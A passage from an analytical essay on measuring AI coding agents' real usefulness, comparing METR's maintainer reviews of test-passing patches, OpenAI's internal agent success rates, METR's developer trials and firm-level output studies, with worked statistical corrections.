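Solving these gives *r* ≈ 22.7% and *p* ≈ 57.6%.

| | AI patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
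| Passed the tests | 57.6% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% | 68% |
| Accepted, after correction | 33.4% | 100% |
| Accepted, as a share of those that passed | 39% | 68% |
| The same, after correction | 58% | 100% |

Maintainers turned down 61% of the test-passing AI patches, or 42% after the correction. METR's "roughly half" lies between the two.

The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accepted a tenth of the bad ones, the share of good patches among those that passed the tests would be about 51% instead of 58%.

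The human patches also had an advantage, because they were final versions that had already satisfied a reviewer, and some maintainers may have recognised them. A human contributor's first draft would probably have done worse, and that lower baseline would have raised the AI models' corrected rates.

### How large the gap is

METR gives the 24.2-point gap a standard error of 2.7, which implies a range of about 19 to 30 points. That range treats the 68% baseline as exact, but the baseline rests on 47 patches and could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. Changing only the baseline to those two values would move the gap to 16 or 29 points. The gap is clearly real, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error suggests.

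It also varies by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether their results reflect the project's standards or how strict that reviewer was.

Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, raised a related objection in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), arguing that good or bad style comes down to the maintainer's opinion. That is partly true, and the human baseline is meant to account for it. But a maintainer's opinion also decides whether code gets merged in real projects, so a measure of mergeability has to include it.

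The maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%, which helps separate matters of taste from serious faults. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%, compared with roughly 59% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. If every accepted patch scored that high, 17% of the human patches and 19% of the AI ones were near misses, rejected despite scoring at least 80%. Most of the gap in acceptance rates would then come from patches that scored below 80%, which made up 15% of the human patches and 41% of the AI ones.

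METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. These numbers are rough because few SWE-bench Verified issues take a person more than an hour. Andrei Maxim, a Ruby developer interviewed by LeadDev, doubted that a 50% success rate was a useful standard, since developers check each result as it arrives.

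### Why maintainers turned down working code

For each rejection, the maintainers named one of three main reasons:

- Core functionality: the patch didn't resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- Breaks other code: the patch damaged something unrelated.
- Code quality: the patch was verbose, for instance, or ignored the project's conventions.

The rejections for core functionality are the most surprising, because all these patches had passed tests meant to check it. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that these made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. Tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a maintainer who knows the project can think of others. Ritter noticed that few patches were rejected for breaking other code and suspected that the projects had too few tests.

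The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its test-passing patches for not working properly. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests failed only on code quality, and the merge rate barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

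Code that works can still have quality problems. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026), which presents a later benchmark, describes a task in which the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program prints the right text today, but if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, most of that message will still go to the error output.

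An earlier, smaller METR study found a wider gap. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's staff read 15 of the patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable.

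The stricter result probably comes from harder conditions. The human solutions in that study averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, and the reviewers counted missing tests against the agent. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and METR had no human baseline to correct for their strictness.

### Good patches that fail the tests

METR assumes in its main results that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). If 3.7% of all failing patches were acceptable, the share of attempts accepted would rise from 22.7% to about 24%.

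But METR didn't pick the 31 patches at random, and one in 27 is statistically compatible with a true share as high as 19%. If the true share were 19%, maintainers would have accepted about 31% of attempts, and the corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to 12.

The true share may be above 3.7%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model often failed them. In 59.4% of these (about 82), the reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

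The audit doesn't affect the finding about patches that passed the tests, because maintainers read all of those patches, and their verdicts don't depend on whether the tests wrongly rejected other patches.

### Compared with merge rates on GitHub

METR's data cover every step that GitHub's pull requests leave out. Each model attempted all 95 issues, so nobody picked easy tasks for the agents, and no developer discarded bad results. If a patch must pass the tests to be submitted as a pull request, the submission rate is 57.6%, the merge rate is 39%, and the end-to-end success rate is 22.7%. If the agents had submitted every patch, the merge rate would also have been 22.7%.

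Both numbers are below the 43% to 83% that Ehsani and colleagues found for agents on GitHub, where developers could discard poor outputs or choose tasks that suited the agent. The gap can't be attributed to those choices alone, because METR's conditions were also harsher. METR counted a maintainer's request for changes as a rejection and gave the agent no feedback or second try. On GitHub, such a request usually starts another round of work, and Copilot got feedback and further tries in many of the pull requests that Nadi studied.

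In 34.9% of all attempts, the patch passed the tests but maintainers rejected it. If the agents had fixed half of these patches after one round of maintainers' comments, the end-to-end success rate would have risen from about 23% to 40%.

METR warns against treating its result as a limit on what the models can do. It thinks better prompts could fix many of the remaining problems, such as ignoring a project's conventions, and it points out that human developers normally get to revise their work. It claims only that someone who reads a 60% benchmark score as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is without further help.

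### Whether the merge rate was rising

The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error of 5.5 points makes this weak evidence. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

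Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that the merge rate hadn't improved since early 2025. It compares three descriptions of METR's five merge rates by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its merge rate from the others. A flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), followed by a single jump in late 2024 (0.0117) and a steady rise (0.0129).

This seems too much to conclude from five data points. With so few, a flat line can predict best even when the real trend is upward, because the slope changes a lot each time one model is removed. The models also came from two companies and mixed mid-priced models with a flagship, so they don't form a clean sequence. And models can improve without the merge rate rising. Claude Opus 4's patches more often failed only on quality, which makes them easier to repair, but they lower the merge rate as much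 as patches that don't work.

### What newer models may change

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, came out in September 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, calls November 2025 a turning point for AI-assisted programming, mainly because of Claude Opus 4.5. Becker, one of METR's researchers, also expected the gap to close. According to The Decoder, Becker thought that even a tenfold shortfall doesn't last long when capabilities double every three to six months.

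SWE-bench Verified scores are no longer very informative. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. If maintainers still accepted only 39% of test-passing patches, they would accept 38% of attempts by a model that scored 97%. Some of the 97% may also come from memory. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's audit found flawed. OpenAI showed that several earlier models could reproduce some of the original fixes, which are public and were probably in their training data.

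Newer benchmarks are meant to score mergeability directly. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench has a "basic" solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" one that also accounts for design and style. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives both rates. The last column is based on the assumption that every tasteful solution also counts as a basic one.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful, as a share of basic |
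|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on one measure and last on the other, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5 was weak on code quality. Three weeks later, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a three-way tie at 34.7% between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so the weakness may not have lasted. But Fable 5's score had risen by more than five points in the meantime, so the two sets of results aren't fully comparable.

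FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warnings task, was made by Cognition, which sells Devin. Maintainers of the projects wrote its criteria, and a solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one that they would refuse a merge over. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version of the benchmark and 45.5% on a harder successor. A solution that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts at the harder tasks must have been mergeable by the maintainers' written criteria.

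These tasks are much larger than the 17-line fixes METR's maintainers read, and they were designed to be difficult. The same is true of the 100 tasks that *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) selected because the best models struggled with them. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on those tasks and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit for incomplete work. On ordinary issues like those in METR's study, maintainers would probably accept a larger share of these models' patches than either benchmark suggests.

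## Which tasks are handed over: OpenAI's research agents and METR's developer trials

In METR's maintainer study, the researchers chose which issues the models would attempt, whereas in ordinary work an agent's users choose its tasks. A success rate based on every assigned task includes bad results that people delete before submitting a pull request. But the rate still depends on which tasks people assign. If they keep the hardest ones for themselves, the agent will look more capable than if it did all of their work.

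OpenAI publishes rates of this kind for the agents that its own research staff use. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished them without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
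|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a new model's training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

### An AI judge and an estimated number of hours

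In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) explained how the company calculates such rates. OpenAI looked at tasks that members of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, had given to coding agents. An AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI used the estimated time a person would need as a stand-in for difficulty, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated this method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

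The 46% isn't comparable with HULA's 8%, although both are shares of assigned tasks, because only Atlassian required a merged pull request for a task to count as a success. Many research tasks, such as watching a training run, would never produce one.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate considerably. If the classifier couldn't tell how a fifth of the tasks had ended, and 46% of the rest succeeded, the success rate across all tasks would be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because a researcher who gives up on an agent probably leaves less evidence of the outcome than one who uses its work.

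The classifier can also make mistakes, but a constant error rate wouldn't explain the rise. If it recognised every success and wrongly passed a tenth of the failures, the true rates would be about 14% in March and 40% in October, a slightly larger increase than OpenAI reported. The classifier could create a false increase only if it became more lenient over time, for instance because newer agents' failures are harder to spot.

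Errors in the estimated hours are unlikely to explain the rise either. Suppose the agents hadn't improved but the time estimates had doubled between March and October. Tasks that OpenAI would have put in the 2-to-4-hour group in March would have been in the 4-to-8-hour group in October, and that group's success rate would have been 23%. It was actually 35%.

Counting only unaided work lowers the rates considerably. In the September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks of the previous six months. Including those successes would have more than doubled the success rate for long tasks. Nadi's data show a similar gap between Copilot's merge rate and the share of pull requests it completed without help.

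### How easier assignments can raise the rate

Suppose a laboratory's agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, close to OpenAI's figures, and that neither rate changes between March and October. The staff assign 100 tasks in each month, but in October they assign more of the easy kind:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tasks assigned | 20 | 60 |
| Monitoring tasks completed | 16 | 48 |
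| Serving-code tasks assigned | 80 | 40 |
| Serving-code tasks completed | 20 | 10 |
| Overall success rate | 36% | 58% |

The overall rate rises by 22 percentage points, almost as much as OpenAI's rate for 2-to-4-hour tasks rose, although the agents are no better at either kind of work. Sorting tasks by length wouldn't prevent this if both kinds took a person about three hours.

One way to correct for the change is to combine October's success rates with March's mix of tasks:

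adjusted rate = sum of (March share of each kind × October success rate for that kind)

In the example, this gives 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 25% = 36%, so the apparent improvement disappears. But the adjustment can't correct for choices within a category. Researchers may have learned to assign the better-defined monitoring tasks and keep the confusing ones for themselves, or to write clearer instructions.

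OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

The choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole 23-point rise in the overall success rate. With success rates of 80% for monitoring tasks and 25% for other tasks, the share of monitoring tasks would have to grow by about 42 percentage points to produce that rise. OpenAI's September report describes a smaller shift. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent use in January and kept growing, while monitoring and technical help also grew noticeably. Researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which should have made success harder.

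The growth in delegation also suggests that the agents improved. Before June 2026, agents worked fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If researchers began with the tasks that suited agents best, the ones they added later should have been harder, and the success rate would have fallen unless the agents improved. But this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show how many of the 23 points came from better agents.

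### Work that nobody delegated

Even if the 46% success rate were measured perfectly, it would describe only the tasks that researchers delegated. If the tasks they kept were on average less suitable for agents, the success rate across all tasks of that length would be lower. The merge rate is an upper bound on acceptable output for the same reason.

Anthropic uses a measure that includes work that people did not hand over to AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

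If the rate covers all work, including work not given to agents, a laboratory can't raise it by withholding hard tasks. But the rate then depends on adoption as well as ability. If a laboratory delegates half of its work and the agents complete 46% of that half, the rate is 23%. It would also be 23% if the laboratory delegated everything and the agents completed 23% of it. Anthropic's 26% also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's figure can include tasks that Claude leads but a person supervises and finishes, whereas OpenAI counts only tasks completed without intervention.

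### Random assignment after developers choose the tasks

In METR's trials, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. This kept developers from using AI mostly for easy tasks, which would be quick whether or not the AI helped. The developers recorded how long each task took. This included any time spent reading and discarding AI output, but a merge rate leaves that time out.

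The first trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster. This result is now mostly of historical interest because they used tools from early 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February but said they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping:

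| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

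The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But withholding even a few tasks can change the result a lot. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, with AI saving 4% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is about 19% across all ten tasks, but only 4% if the developer withholds those two.

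Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the tasks that developers submit, but it can't correct for the tasks they withhold. OpenAI's data probably include too many tasks that suit agents, whereas METR's trial included too few. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are likely to be lower bounds.

### How far METR's estimate could be off

The argument for a lower bound depends on developers being able to tell which tasks would benefit most from AI. Developers in the first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, which gives some reason to doubt that they could. But people can overestimate the average benefit and still know which tasks benefit more than others. The bias would run in the opposite direction only if the withheld tasks would benefit less than the submitted ones, which seems unlikely.

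*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how large the bias could be. The reanalysis started from an overall speed-up of about 6%, which rose to about 20% after adjusting for how the effect varied across tasks and developers. The assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a high result, so the 20% illustrates how much selection could matter and isn't a best guess. Developers who never joined could still have benefited more than any adjustment based on the participants would suggest.

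METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay presumably made developers less willing to work without AI, so the trial itself caused some of the selection. But METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

Several other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit:

- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to the group without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest ones, the recorded average for work without AI would be too short.
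- Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to say how much time a task had taken.
- The quality of the finished work sometimes differed. With AI, for example, a developer might write more tests or documentation.
- Some developers chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, so the time they saved on a task may not reflect its value to them.

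METR judged these problems less severe than the selection effects. Based on conversations with participants, it thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

METR could change the trial's design by giving every developer the same fixed tasks. This would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work. METR could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to AI or no AI. That would reduce selection among tasks, but it would make it harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI and require more developers to detect the same effect. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

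### Issues resolved across whole companies

Measuring a company's total output avoids both kinds of selection, because the total includes the tasks people kept for themselves and reflects the time they lost on discarded code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measures total output with data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Its August version covers 718 firms, 700,000 workers and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026.

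Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in June and another waits until the following March. If the first firm's code output grows by 40% in the meantime and the second's by 10%, they would attribute the extra 30 percentage points to agents. The second firm's growth serves as the estimate of how much the first firm's output would have grown without agents.

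After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But they didn't resolve significantly more Jira issues or complete significantly more "epics", which are whole projects or features. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. These firms counted an issue as resolved once its code was in use, so the number of resolved issues doesn't depend on how many pull requests the work took.

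Issue counts could miss an improvement if developers started taking on larger issues. To check for this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

A November revision changed the main result. The new version has data from 655 firms up to August 2026 and finds that resolved issues rose by 13.7%, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The table compares the two versions, and its August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

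| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Small and not significant | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The newer estimate for resolved issues is above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. Better agents may explain part of the difference, since the revision adds five months of data, but the set of firms also changed. The claim that agents increased code but not finished work is therefore out of date, or at least too strong.

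Finished work still grew much less than the amount of code. With 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more resolved issues, firms resolved about 16% fewer issues per pull request than they otherwise would have. A merge rate can't show this drop, because it stays the same if developers need more pull requests per issue and reviewers merge the same share of them.

### Why more code led to few extra resolved issues

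Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. In the August version, the share of pull requests where a reviewer asked for changes rose 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%, while the average size of a pull request didn't change significantly. That suggests the code needed more repair, but Pipeline Mag offers another explanation. A junior engineer the researchers interviewed said their company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. If many firms did the same, reviewers would ask for more changes even if the code was no worse.

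Reviewers may have prevented the extra code from causing more bugs. Woodruff reports that the revised paper found no significant change in bug reports per developer. The paper also estimated that review work rose by 43.4% and coding work fell by 22.7%, so some of the time agents saved went into checking code.

The number of resolved issues may also understate the benefit of agents. Small improvements take little effort with an agent, and a developer may fix an awkward function or add a test without opening a Jira issue. The number of issues a team can resolve also depends on how many its managers write.

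A weakness of the design is that firms choose when to adopt agents. Chen and Stratton assume that early, late and non-adopting firms would have followed similar paths without agents. They argue that adoption times differ largely because security checks, legal approval and trials take longer at some firms, for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm might also buy agents just as it starts an ambitious project, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include some of the project's extra work.

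The estimates also describe adoption by firms, not use by individual employees. A firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use the agents, which is one reason Chen and Stratton find smaller increases in coding than some other researchers. A 13.7% rise in resolved issues could come from a few engineers who delegate a lot or from many who delegate a little, so it can't be converted into a success rate per task.

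*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers by matching those who used AI tools with others. By the time developers had autonomous agents, commits had risen by a cumulative 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Pipeline Mag cites figures from the same study for more than 500,000 developers, whose commits rose by 240% and projects by 80%, but releases again by only 30%.
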